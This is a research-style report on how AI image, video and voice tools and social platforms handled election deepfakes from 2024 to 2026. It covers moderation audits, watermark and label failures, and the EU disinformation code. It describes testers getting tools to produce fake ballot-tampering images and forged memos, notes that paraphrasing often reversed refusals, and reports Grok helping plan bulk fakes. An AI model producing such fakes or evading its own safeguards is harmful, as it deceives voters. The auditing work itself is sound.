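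Stability AI told reporters that it had changed its policy on 1 March 2024 to explicitly ban creating disinformation, and that it was still putting the change into effect (CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*).

### Eighteen weeks of the same requests

A Princeton team later sent the same 400 requests to three image-generation services every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024 (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*). The services were OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and StarryAI, an art-focused service that ran a modified open model.

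The team based its requests on headlines from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not. It sampled 25 headlines for each of eight politicians, including everyone on the two presidential tickets. Where a politician had too few, it used headlines about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name. A language model then turned each headline into a description of a photograph and wrote a paraphrase of it. The design's main strength is that the requests resemble what people were reading that summer. But many describe ordinary scenes such as a rally, so a service that accepts one hasn't necessarily failed.

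OpenAI blocked 17% of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI blocked 15%, and StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI and Stability AI behaved very differently despite their similar totals.

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before the election, when its blocking rate jumped to roughly 64%, 85 times the rate of the week before. For people on the presidential tickets, the rate reached 96%. The surge ended two weeks after the vote. Greene and his co-authors found no clear policy change that would explain it. Stability AI seems to have turned on the blocking for the end of the campaign, after early voting had begun in many states. The company could block pictures of candidates but chose not to for most of the campaign. That does not prove it had ignored its March policy, which banned disinformation, because many of the requests were not disinformation.

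OpenAI's main safeguard was to rewrite each request it accepted before passing it to DALL·E. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still named a politician, mostly because the software had mistaken "Vance" for a first name. A user who asked for Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, got an image of an anonymous politician. Greene and his co-authors concluded that this made the tool of little use for political deepfakes, even though it accepted more than four in five requests.

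The refusals were inconsistent. When OpenAI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the paraphrase only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. Across all the services, only three requests were blocked in all 18 weeks.

Microsoft, which signed the accord, supported the research, but none of the three tools studied was a Microsoft product. The study did not cover open models that people run on their own computers, where safeguards are missing or easy to remove. Greene and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that most misleading political content comes from ordinary users, who lack the skill or hardware to adapt such models. That was a fair description of 2024, but they expect it to become less accurate as consumer hardware improves.

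### Public figures in the image and video tools of 2025

OpenAI relaxed its rules when it launched a new image model in 2025. By that October, ChatGPT would draw JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York, according to tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The centre asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest (CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025)).

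Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, allowed all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini had been one of the strictest tools in the center's testing, but after an update to its image generation that October, it made realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, the former New York governor then running for mayor. Grok and Meta AI both tried to depict Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's rival, but neither produced a good likeness.

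OpenAI's new video app, Sora, was the strictest of all. It showed a real person only if that person had opted in by making a "cameo" for others to use, and its videos carried metadata and watermarks. But within a day of its release, the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with it, using more sophisticated methods than the Tow Center's.

The Tow Center's results measure how far companies let users depict real people. They do not count election fakes, since a picture of Vance at a protest need not deceive anyone. They also show that OpenAI had stopped doing what it promised in January 2024. That promise covered that year's elections, and neither it nor the accord stopped the company from changing its policy afterwards.

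### The Brennan Center's tests of 2026

The Brennan Center's 2026 study had two parts that gave nearly opposite results.

In the first, the testers posed as people who believed in election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They put false claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on topics such as rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. Every chatbot disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, said in an interview that this surprised him, since chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

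The chatbots' overall verdicts were more accurate than the details they gave. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some of the bad citations were not chatbot errors. Norden said that many broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

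In the second part, the center tried to make fake images, video and audio supporting the same conspiracy theories. Every tool produced convincing fakes. They included a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a forged federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions. Norden said the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials. Norden also said the lettering, which might have given a fake away a couple of years earlier, was now very convincing.

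The tools did not all behave alike:

- **ChatGPT** made a clean copy of the fake Homeland Security memo only in its faster mode.
- **Runway**, a company best known for video generation, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail. Ahmed, who worked on the study, found the change easy to reverse and argued that an outright refusal would sometimes be better.
- **Grok** was the exception when the center asked chatbots to help plan fakes in bulk. Most declined at that point. Grok went ahead, with the remark that its rules did not list election disinformation as a forbidden activity. In a later run the remark was gone but the help was not.
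- **Gemini** put a visible watermark on the pictures it made in the spring.
- **Meta AI** refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting.

Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI fakes, including their own, and some invented stories about where a picture came from. They did little better in Ahmed's later check, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026).

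The chatbots did best with written answers, which the Munich accord left out, and worst with images, which it was written to address. One likely reason is that a chatbot can draw on years of published rebuttals to answer an old claim about voting machines, and the correct answer is the same whoever asks. The right response to an image request depends on how the user will use the picture, which the tool has to infer. The same drawing of a stuffed ballot box could illustrate a hoax or a civics lesson. Ahmed was more hopeful, arguing that the companies had already dealt with election disinformation in text and could extend that work to images with modest changes.

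### The October 2026 retest

In October, shortly before the midterms, the center repeated its image requests on the same six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one company.

That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes of election fraud in the spring. In October it consistently answered such requests with cartoons. The gap between its modes had also closed, since the faster version drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused.

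Google's Gemini, by contrast, produced more realistic pictures than in the spring, and they no longer carried a visible watermark, although an invisible one remained (EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026)). A voter scrolling past would therefore see no warning in the picture itself. Step 1 of the accord doesn't require a visible mark, so Google could have complied with it throughout 2026 and still made its fakes harder for people to spot.

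Meta AI produced the fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused in April, though it garbled some of the text. The other generators changed little.

The title "More Willing than Ever" overstates these results. Of six generators, one became stricter and two looser, and Google's change had more to do with realism and marking than with willingness. The case against Meta AI rests mainly on one document. AlgorithmWatch notes that the output of image tools is largely random, so auditors need very large samples, and the Princeton team's paraphrases show that rewording a request can easily reverse a refusal. A single request that failed in April and succeeded in October may therefore reflect either a change at Meta or chance. The evidence on OpenAI is stronger because ChatGPT responded the same way across the fraud requests.

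### Voices

None of the earlier tests covered voice tools, although the best-documented fake of the 2024 US campaign was a recording. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) says the cloned Biden message sent to New Hampshire voters reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. After the election, the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Better safeguards at the voice companies could explain that, but so could the $6 million fine, or campaigns deciding that such calls were not worth the trouble.

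The Brennan Center's 2026 study included audio, and its finding that every tool made convincing fakes applies there too. But the examples Norden discussed in his interview were images and documents, so there is much less public evidence on voice tools than on image tools.

### What the companies answer

OpenAI said it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two major tickets in the month before the 2024 election, as Greene and colleagues note. The figure is good evidence that the filter was working at scale, but poor evidence of how many fakes it prevented, because the count would include birthday cards and jokes as well as hoaxes, and OpenAI didn't say how many requests got through.

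There is some outside support for the companies' claim that their rules mattered in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) interviewed campaign professionals and concluded in 2025 that company policies had helped prevent harmful uses of AI in that election. It also warned that those norms were crumbling as image and voice cloning improved. Campaign professionals are well placed to know what their own side avoided, but they would know less about anonymous hoaxers or foreign operations.

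Action against accounts can catch some of those. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A filter that checks each request separately would probably have missed this, because a request for a news article looks innocent. But the operation produced text, which the accord did not cover, and the case is weak evidence of how companies treat people who make election images. Other companies have disclosed less about enforcement. In its 2024 reply to Senator Warner, Adobe mentioned no content policy or enforcement for its image generator, Firefly, according to the Brennan Center.

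The companies also argue that strict filters suppress legitimate speech. When OpenAI loosened its image rules in 2025, Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures who object can opt out through a form. OpenAI took a different view of Sora, saying that highly realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception.

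Politicians have strengthened Jang's case by using the tools themselves. Cuomo's first advertisement of the 2025 general election campaign showed an AI version of him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted AI videos mocking Vance. A ban on depicting real politicians would stop both. It could also block legitimate images, as happened late in 2024 when Stability AI began blocking nearly every picture of the candidates, including ones of ordinary campaigning.

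The argument is much weaker for the material the Brennan Center obtained. A forged federal memo or a photograph of ballot tampering does not caricature anybody, and its effect depends on viewers believing it is real. ChatGPT's behaviour in October 2026 also suggests that the conflict is smaller than the companies imply. A cartoon leaves room for mockery and political comment, and few people will mistake it for evidence.

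### Why 2024 and 2026 do not make a trend

The tests do not establish that safeguards have collapsed, even though the figure was 41% in early 2024 and every tool failed in 2026.

| Test | When | What the testers requested | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Early 2024 | 40 fakes about candidates and voting | Share of runs that gave a realistic, misleading picture |
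| Greene and colleagues | August to November 2024 | 400 photographs based on news headlines | Share of requests blocked |
| CJR | Published October 2025 | 15 public figures at a protest | Which people a tool would depict |
| Ahmed | February to August 2026, with a retest in October | Fakes supporting election conspiracy theories | Whether each tool produced convincing fakes |

The 41% is a share of attempts. "Every tool" means each one failed at least some of the time, and by that standard all four tools failed in 2024 too. The 2026 requests concentrated on voting, where the 2024 tools had already done badly. Neither 2024 test included Gemini or Meta AI, the two tools that loosened in October 2026, so there is no baseline for them from those tests.

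Scores also depend on picture quality. DreamStudio's image errors lowered its score in 2024, so a tool with the same filter and a better image model would have had a higher, and therefore worse, score. Some of the apparent decline since then may reflect better image models rather than weaker filters.

Results also depend on when a tool is tested. Greene and his co-authors point out that a test of Stability AI in mid-October 2024 would have given a very different answer from one run a week later. The same could be true of the Brennan Center's retest, which would not reflect any filters that a company tightened in the last days before the midterms. The safest comparison over time is between the center's two rounds, which used the same requests on the same six generators, but it covers only a few months of 2026.

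## Do platforms detect and label synthetic content?

Some tools that made convincing election fakes in 2026 also marked them, as Gemini did with its invisible watermark. Voters learn of such a mark only if the platform finds it and shows a label. In September 2026, researchers uploaded fresh AI-made images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 61% of them (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The team also searched the four platforms for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and only 33% of the realistic fakes they found carried a platform label.

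### One video, from the tool to the voter

Suppose someone asks a video generator for a clip of a county official admitting that she changed the vote totals, and the generator complies.

The generator should first mark the clip. Depending on the maker, it writes Content Credentials into the file, fills in an ordinary metadata field, hides a watermark in the picture or adds a visible logo. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 15 of the 17 files they made with ten popular tools. The other two, from Luma, carried only a visible logo. A company may also mark one product's output but not another's. OpenAI marked clips from its Sora app, but the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a logo, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

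When an uploader edits a clip or an app compresses it, the new copy may lack the metadata. TikTok has acknowledged that labels based on this metadata can disappear when people edit a video or re-upload it elsewhere, and therefore began adding invisible watermarks. Only TikTok can read those watermarks, so they don't help when a clip appears on Facebook.

The platform then looks for a mark, but it may not check where the mark is stored. IPTC, the standards body behind a common metadata field for AI content, described the mismatches that existed in March 2026. Meta AI used the IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in different versions of Content Credentials. Instagram apparently checked the IPTC field and ignored Content Credentials. LinkedIn did the reverse, so it missed everything from Meta AI. Pinterest checked both but could interpret only the simpler version of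 Content Credentials that OpenAI used. A platform that finds no mark can still run a classifier, but classifiers make errors.

A platform that identifies a synthetic clip still has to put the label where people will see it. In data Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, every AI label on TikTok and X was directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, one or two taps away.

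Finally, voters have to notice the label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that between 1 and 29 October 2024, Facebook displayed its "AI info" label more than 380 billion times, and users tapped it or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or roughly once in every 15,000 displays. This is a rough measure that understates attention, since people can notice a label without tapping it. But the display count doesn't measure attention either, because Meta counted a "view" whenever the label appeared, whether or not anybody read it.

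The clip may lose its marks again if a viewer saves it and posts it elsewhere. All eight platforms in the Post's test stripped the Content Credentials from its video. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most marks still disappeared after upload, although OpenAI and Google could identify their own files afterwards with their verification tools. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

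### How small losses add up

An AI video gets a label because of a mark only if the tool that made it adds the mark, the mark survives until upload, the platform can read it, and the platform then shows a visible label. Some videos fail at each step, so the share of AI videos labelled this way is the product of the pass rates at the four steps.

The figures below are invented to show the effect.

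| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Videos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks the video | 80% | 800 |
| The mark survives editing and upload | 75% | 600 |
| The platform reads the mark | 80% | 480 |
| The platform shows a visible label | 85% | 408 |

No single step looks bad, yet 592 of the 1,000 videos go without a label. If half of viewers notice a label when there is one, and labelled and unlabelled videos are equally popular, a label is noticed in only about one viewing in five.

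Fixing the weakest step alone, so that every mark survived, would raise the share labelled from 41% to only 54%. Yet a single broken step is enough to prevent labelling entirely, as happened with Meta AI's images on LinkedIn.

Classifiers and uploaders' disclosures can catch some of what the marks miss. If they caught a quarter of the remaining 592 videos, the total would reach 556. But averages like these overstate how well the system works in elections, because a person who wants to deceive voters will not disclose that a video is synthetic and has good reason to use a tool that leaves no mark.

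### What the platforms say they do

| Platform | What uploaders must do | What the platform labels automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Disclose realistic AI video and audio, and since 2 December 2026 realistic images too | Files with industry-standard marks, since May 2024 |
| TikTok | Label realistic AI content, a rule more than a year old by May 2024 | Output of its own AI effects, and files with Content Credentials since 9 May 2024 |
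| YouTube | Disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, since mid-March 2024 | Output of its own AI tools, files with Content Credentials, and since May 2026 whatever its internal detection system finds |
| X | Nothing, as of August 2026, although they may add a label | Some AI content, by a method it has not published |

LinkedIn said in 2024 that it would use Content Credentials. The label is a small tag in the corner of an image, and users can tap it for details, according to Social Media Today. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* reported that LinkedIn conceded it could not yet identify all AI-generated content.

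Until December 2026, Meta told users on a help page that realistic images needed no label, and gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example. So someone who posted an invented photograph of ballot-stuffing during the midterm campaign broke no disclosure rule on Facebook or Instagram, and only automatic detection could have produced a label. Meta changed the rule a month after the vote. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reported that Meta would also limit the reach of undisclosed AI content and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it.

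X started labelling AI content late. In June 2024 it told Senator Warner that it was still developing a label for users' own AI posts. In January 2026 a UK parliamentary briefing cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found no specific AI-labelling measures on X beyond Community Notes. By August X had a label for users' own AI posts and another for posts flagged by its system. In November it showed a version that would explain why the system had flagged a post (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

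In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for realistic AI content from the description to just below the player, or on top of the picture in short videos. A label does not affect whether YouTube recommends a video or lets it earn money, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026).

TikTok prohibits harmfully misleading AI content even when it is labelled, according to its *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), which cites the Munich accord as evidence of the company's vigilance.

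The companies also report large labelling totals. TikTok had labelled more than three billion items by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). Meta counted over 360 million labelled items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram in those 29 days of October 2024. Neither company reports how many items it missed, so the totals could reflect good detection or just a large volume of AI content.

### Uploading known fakes

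Outsiders can estimate that missing number by posting AI content they made themselves and checking whether it is labelled. The main advantage of this method is that they know every post is AI-generated.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content over three weeks in 2025 and published the results that October. It put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app generator.

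The Washington Post ran a much smaller test in the same month. Its reporters posted one Sora video, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description. One clip is not enough to estimate a success rate. The test is also a little unfair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to use the standard for images but not for video. TikTok's and LinkedIn's promises did not have that limit.

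In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own test on 21 September, using an empty account and the 17 files from ten tools.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
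| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's rise from worst to best probably reflects some real improvement. In September it labelled all the files from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used, so it had probably begun reading marks it used to ignore. The size of the improvement is less certain, because all the September uploads came from one account on one day and every file showed a person walking down a street. Indicator had found that even the device used for the upload could affect the result.

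TikTok's results are harder to reconcile with its May 2024 announcement that it had begun reading Content Credentials. It did not label the Post's Sora clip in 2025, and in September 2026 it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both carried credentials that a free public tool could verify. It did label everything from Gemini and Grok. TikTok evidently reads some companies' credentials and misses others, which is much less than its announcement implied.

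YouTube labelled a Luma clip that had no machine-readable mark, presumably using its new detection system, but did not label clips from Grok and OpenAI that had Content Credentials.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results, and said that labelling was a work in progress. Google told the Post that adoption of the standard would take time. Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two audits, but David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This seems too sweeping for LinkedIn, which had labelled everything it received from Google and OpenAI.

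None of these tests can show that a company broke the Munich accord, because the accord's steps had lapsed by then. The September files also weren't about elections, and a platform might check a clip of a candidate more closely than one of a pedestrian.

### What researchers found on real posts

Tests that upload known fakes measure detection under easy conditions, because the testers leave the identifying marks in place. Field studies use posts made by people outside the study, and usually find that platforms do worse.

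There were almost no platform labels to study in early 2024. A study by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found none on 120 popular Facebook pages with many AI images, probably because Meta had not yet begun labelling.

By June 2025 labels were common but depended on uploaders' honesty. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study by AI Forensics, looked at top search results on TikTok and Instagram. On TikTok, 58% of the AI posts in one round of data had no label, and 41% had none in a later round. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 AI posts had one. In the whole study, the researchers saw just one label that a platform had added itself. TikTok users labelled about half of fully synthetic videos but only 17% of those that mixed AI material with real footage, an obvious technique for a political hoax.

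Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. They counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically imitated people, places or events that exist or could exist and would appear authentic to a viewer with little digital experience. Of the 400 examined posts found through risk-related keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those had a platform label. This sample is too small to rank the four platforms, and sampling error alone means the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The posts also came from keyword searches over a short period, so the results don't measure labelling across each platform as a whole.

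The study found many AI depictions of politicians, as well as invented war footage. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves. Uploaders applied only about 40% of those on Instagram and TikTok, down from nearly all in 2025.

The evidence on how quickly platforms remove deepfakes is thin. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the deepfakes again two to four weeks later, one had disappeared from Instagram and three from TikTok, but none from X or YouTube. They couldn't tell whether the platform or the user had deleted them. Their method also misses the fastest removals, because a deepfake that a moderator removed within an hour would never have entered the sample.

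Studies of particular elections are smaller still:

- **Poland, 2025.** AI Forensics' *Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025) reported that TikTok had failed to detect four videos containing AI-generated disinformation about the presidential election. The study was mainly about a different kind of label, which points users to official election information, and nearly 80% of the videos alleging fraud lacked it.
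- **The Netherlands, 2025.** Researchers found little AI content before the October election, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of ordinary political posts, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).
- **Hungary, 2026.** Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, found that 73% of the people it surveyed had seen deepfakes on social media during the campaign, and it blamed government actors for producing many of them. One apparent fake of the opposition leader Péter Magyar, who went on to win, appeared on Facebook in November 2025. Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case and then dropped it because the video had been removed, WITNESS, a human rights group, reported.

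Rijsbosch and colleagues, summarising several other small election audits by AI Forensics, write that most of the AI posts had no label. Science Feedback (2026) measured misinformation on several platforms in Europe and found labels on only 16.5% of AI-made false or misleading posts. Health was the largest subject in that sample, so the figure is only a loose guide to elections. It still suggests that labels are rarest on the posts that most need them, as one would expect if people who mean to mislead avoid having their posts marked.

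### Political advertisements

Advertisements should be easier to police than ordinary posts, because the platform has a paying customer and can ask questions before the ad runs. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have specific disclosure rules for political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Meta also says it labels ad images that advertisers created or significantly edited with AI, whether they used Meta's tools or someone else's.

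The 2026 midterms had many ads to which these rules could apply. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, counted 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads in May and at least 164 by September, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By late October the number identified had passed 200, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

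Franz and Ridout (2026), who work on the Wesleyan count, report in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI. They blame a patchwork of state laws. The project finds ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, so it is more likely to miss ads that have none, and the true share without disclosure may be higher than its list indicates.

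Whether a video carries a label may depend little on the risk it poses, as two Texas videos show. A cartoonish parody of Donald Trump as a baby carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no disclosure on a more sophisticated AI attack video that Senator John Cornyn posted in January 2026, which portrayed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". Neither was likely to fool many people. The National Republican Senatorial Committee's deepfake of the Democratic candidate James Talarico was more realistic, and its only disclosure was the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner, according to The American Prospect.

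The only large count of disclosure on Meta's ads covers commercial brands. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined ad files from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram and flagged 3,379 of them as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). As a seller of detection tools, the company benefits if the problem looks large, and its software will have flagged some ads wrongly, but the disclosure rate would still be very low at any plausible error rate. Political ads face stricter rules, so their disclosure rate may be higher.

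### Wrong labels

Platforms can fairly reply to much of this that labelling more posts means labelling more of them wrongly. The Post noted that tools which detect AI from patterns in the picture had proved unreliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 of every 10,000 uploads are AI-made, and that a classifier catches 600 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,000 others. It would apply 600 correct labels and 180 false ones, so nearly a quarter of its labels would be wrong. That share rises as AI content becomes rarer.

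Marks can also mislead, because they can record the use of an AI tool without showing how much the tool changed. In 2024, Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label that relied on industry-standard signals. Photographers complained that it was appearing on real photographs with minor edits, and Meta responded by changing the wording to "AI info" (Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*).

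People also find synthetic content hard to detect. The three researchers who examined the 500 posts for the 2026 audit had long experience with AI content, but they agreed only moderately on some criteria before discussing their differences. Five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI had a platform label.

The platforms handle labelling errors through appeals. YouTube lets creators remove a label added by its detection system, unless the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has Content Credentials showing that it is fully AI-generated. This is sensible, because the label is hardest to remove where the evidence is strongest. Instagram also offers a review, and admits that its systems "may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Its mistakes will now harm users more, because it reduces the reach of posts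 it flags as undisclosed AI content as well as labelling them.

The risk of error doesn't excuse the failures in the upload tests, because most of those files carried a standard mark identifying them as AI-made, so the platforms didn't need a classifier to label them.

### What labels do to belief

Even a correct label may not have its intended effect. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found mixed results, according to a review by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Labels can tell people that AI made a picture and can help against misinformation. They can also lower belief in true claims accompanied by AI images and raise belief in misleading AI content that has no label. The review cites two 2026 studies, one led by Höltervennhoff and one by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, as evidence on both sides. Among those who doubt that labels work, it cites Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who studied the continued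 influence of deepfake videos on people who had received a warning.

A label describes how a clip was made, so it can mislead viewers about whether the clip's claims are true. The committee's fake video of Talarico showed him reading out old social media posts that he really had written. A viewer who took "AI Generated" to mean "false" would have wrongly concluded that he hadn't written the posts, and one who missed the label would have believed he had recorded himself reading them. Fact-checkers assess whether claims are true, but Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025.

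The effect on unlabelled posts is the most troubling finding for the platforms' present systems. Users who learn to expect a label on AI content may reasonably assume that an unlabelled video is real. With a third of deepfakes labelled, the other two-thirds could therefore seem more credible. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, similarly warned, in response to Indicator's results, that inconsistent labelling could have unexpected consequences for trust online. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens to election posts on a real platform at the labelling rates found in 2026.

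Labels may also discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI, since some of the 2026 experiments found that people engage less with posts that carry an AI label. The TikTok data from June 2025 showed no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Meta's new rule gives creators a reason to disclose by reducing the reach of those who don't, but it works only when Meta's systems catch them.

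## What did the EU's disinformation code change?

Platforms publish large labelling totals but rarely say how much synthetic content they missed. In the European Union, several had agreed to estimate how common deceptive material was on their services. Since 2022, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation has specified which figures signatories should report for each tactic and country. It is older and far more detailed than the Munich accord, so it is a good test of whether proper reporting rules make a pledge work better.

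### The 2018 version and its critics

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a forum of interested parties that produced the first code. The companies that signed it voluntarily accepted obligations under five headings, and then wrote annual assessments of their own performance.

The first thorough outside check came from Europe's national broadcasting regulators, working together as ERGA. ERGA (2020) found the measures so general that signatories could carry them out only in part or, in some cases, not at all. Platforms used different definitions and procedures, and TikTok, WhatsApp and Messenger had not signed. The regulators wanted to replace self-regulation with co-regulation, in which companies help to write rules that public authorities back up. But they also credited the signatories with action under all five of the code's headings and called the code an important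 step in building a new relationship with them.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (September 2020) covered the code's first 12 months. It drew on the companies' self-assessments, ERGA's monitoring, the Commission's own report on the 2019 elections and a study it had commissioned. That study, the *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), concluded that the code had "produced positive results". But the consensus it found among the people it consulted was that a code was needed and that the EU should take the lead, which doesn't show that any platform changed what it does.

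The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU runs its programmes, was harsher in *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021). According to the auditors' announcement, carried by EUbusiness, the code had pioneered an approach that led platforms to give more prominence to authoritative sources early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had not held platforms accountable or induced them to do more against disinformation themselves.

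The Transparency Centre's official page, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, still describes the 2018 version as "an effective tool to limit the spread of online disinformation". The auditors' verdict is hard to reconcile with that description, and the 2018 version produced too few comparable figures to show which assessment is right. In guidance published in May 2021, the Commission asked for clear performance indicators and more consistent application across platforms and countries.

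### How the 2022 code works

Thirty-four signatories presented the rewritten code on 16 June 2022, more than twice as many as had signed the first. The new code contains over 40 commitments, divided into 128 measures, each with its own reporting duties.

Commitment 14, on manipulative behaviour, shows how the layers fit together. It is a general promise to have policies against manipulation and to agree with other signatories on what counts. Under Measure 14.2, a signatory keeps an up-to-date list of those policies and explains how it applies them. A "qualitative reporting element" calls for a written account of enforcement in each member state. "Service level indicators" call for numbers, including how many instances of each tactic the company found, what it did about them, how many people saw the content before and after the company acted, and what share of all content on the service the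 tactic made up.

The EU's disinformation code asks for prevalence estimates, which would supply the denominator missing from nearly every company figure on synthetic content. It asks for them only for tactics where "such prevalence estimate is possible to compute".

Each signatory chooses which measures to accept for each of its services, lists them in a subscription document and gives reasons for leaving others out. It can later drop measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable" if it explains why, and it can leave the code by notifying the code's task-force. The Commission chairs this task-force, which includes signatories, regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. The largest platforms and search engines report every six months and other signatories once a year. All publish their reports in an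 online Transparency Centre. Until July 2025, when the code became part of the system of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that reported badly faced no formal penalty under the code.

By February 2025 the code had 42 signatories, at least 18 of them fact-checkers or civil society groups. These groups also make commitments and file reports, and the task-force includes some of the signatory companies' sharpest critics. Among makers of AI tools, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe are signatories, but OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Stability AI and Midjourney are not.

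### What the code says about AI-made content

Commitment 14 lists "malicious deep fakes" among the practices that signatories will not allow, alongside fake accounts, impersonation and hack-and-leak operations. Its numerical indicators therefore apply to deepfakes in principle.

Commitment 15 is the one written specifically for AI. Companies that operate AI systems and spread AI-made content through their services promise "to take into consideration" the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. In June 2022 the Act was still a proposal, so its rules could change. Under Measure 15.1 the companies promise to "establish or confirm" policies against the prohibited practices, "such as warning users and proactively detect such content".

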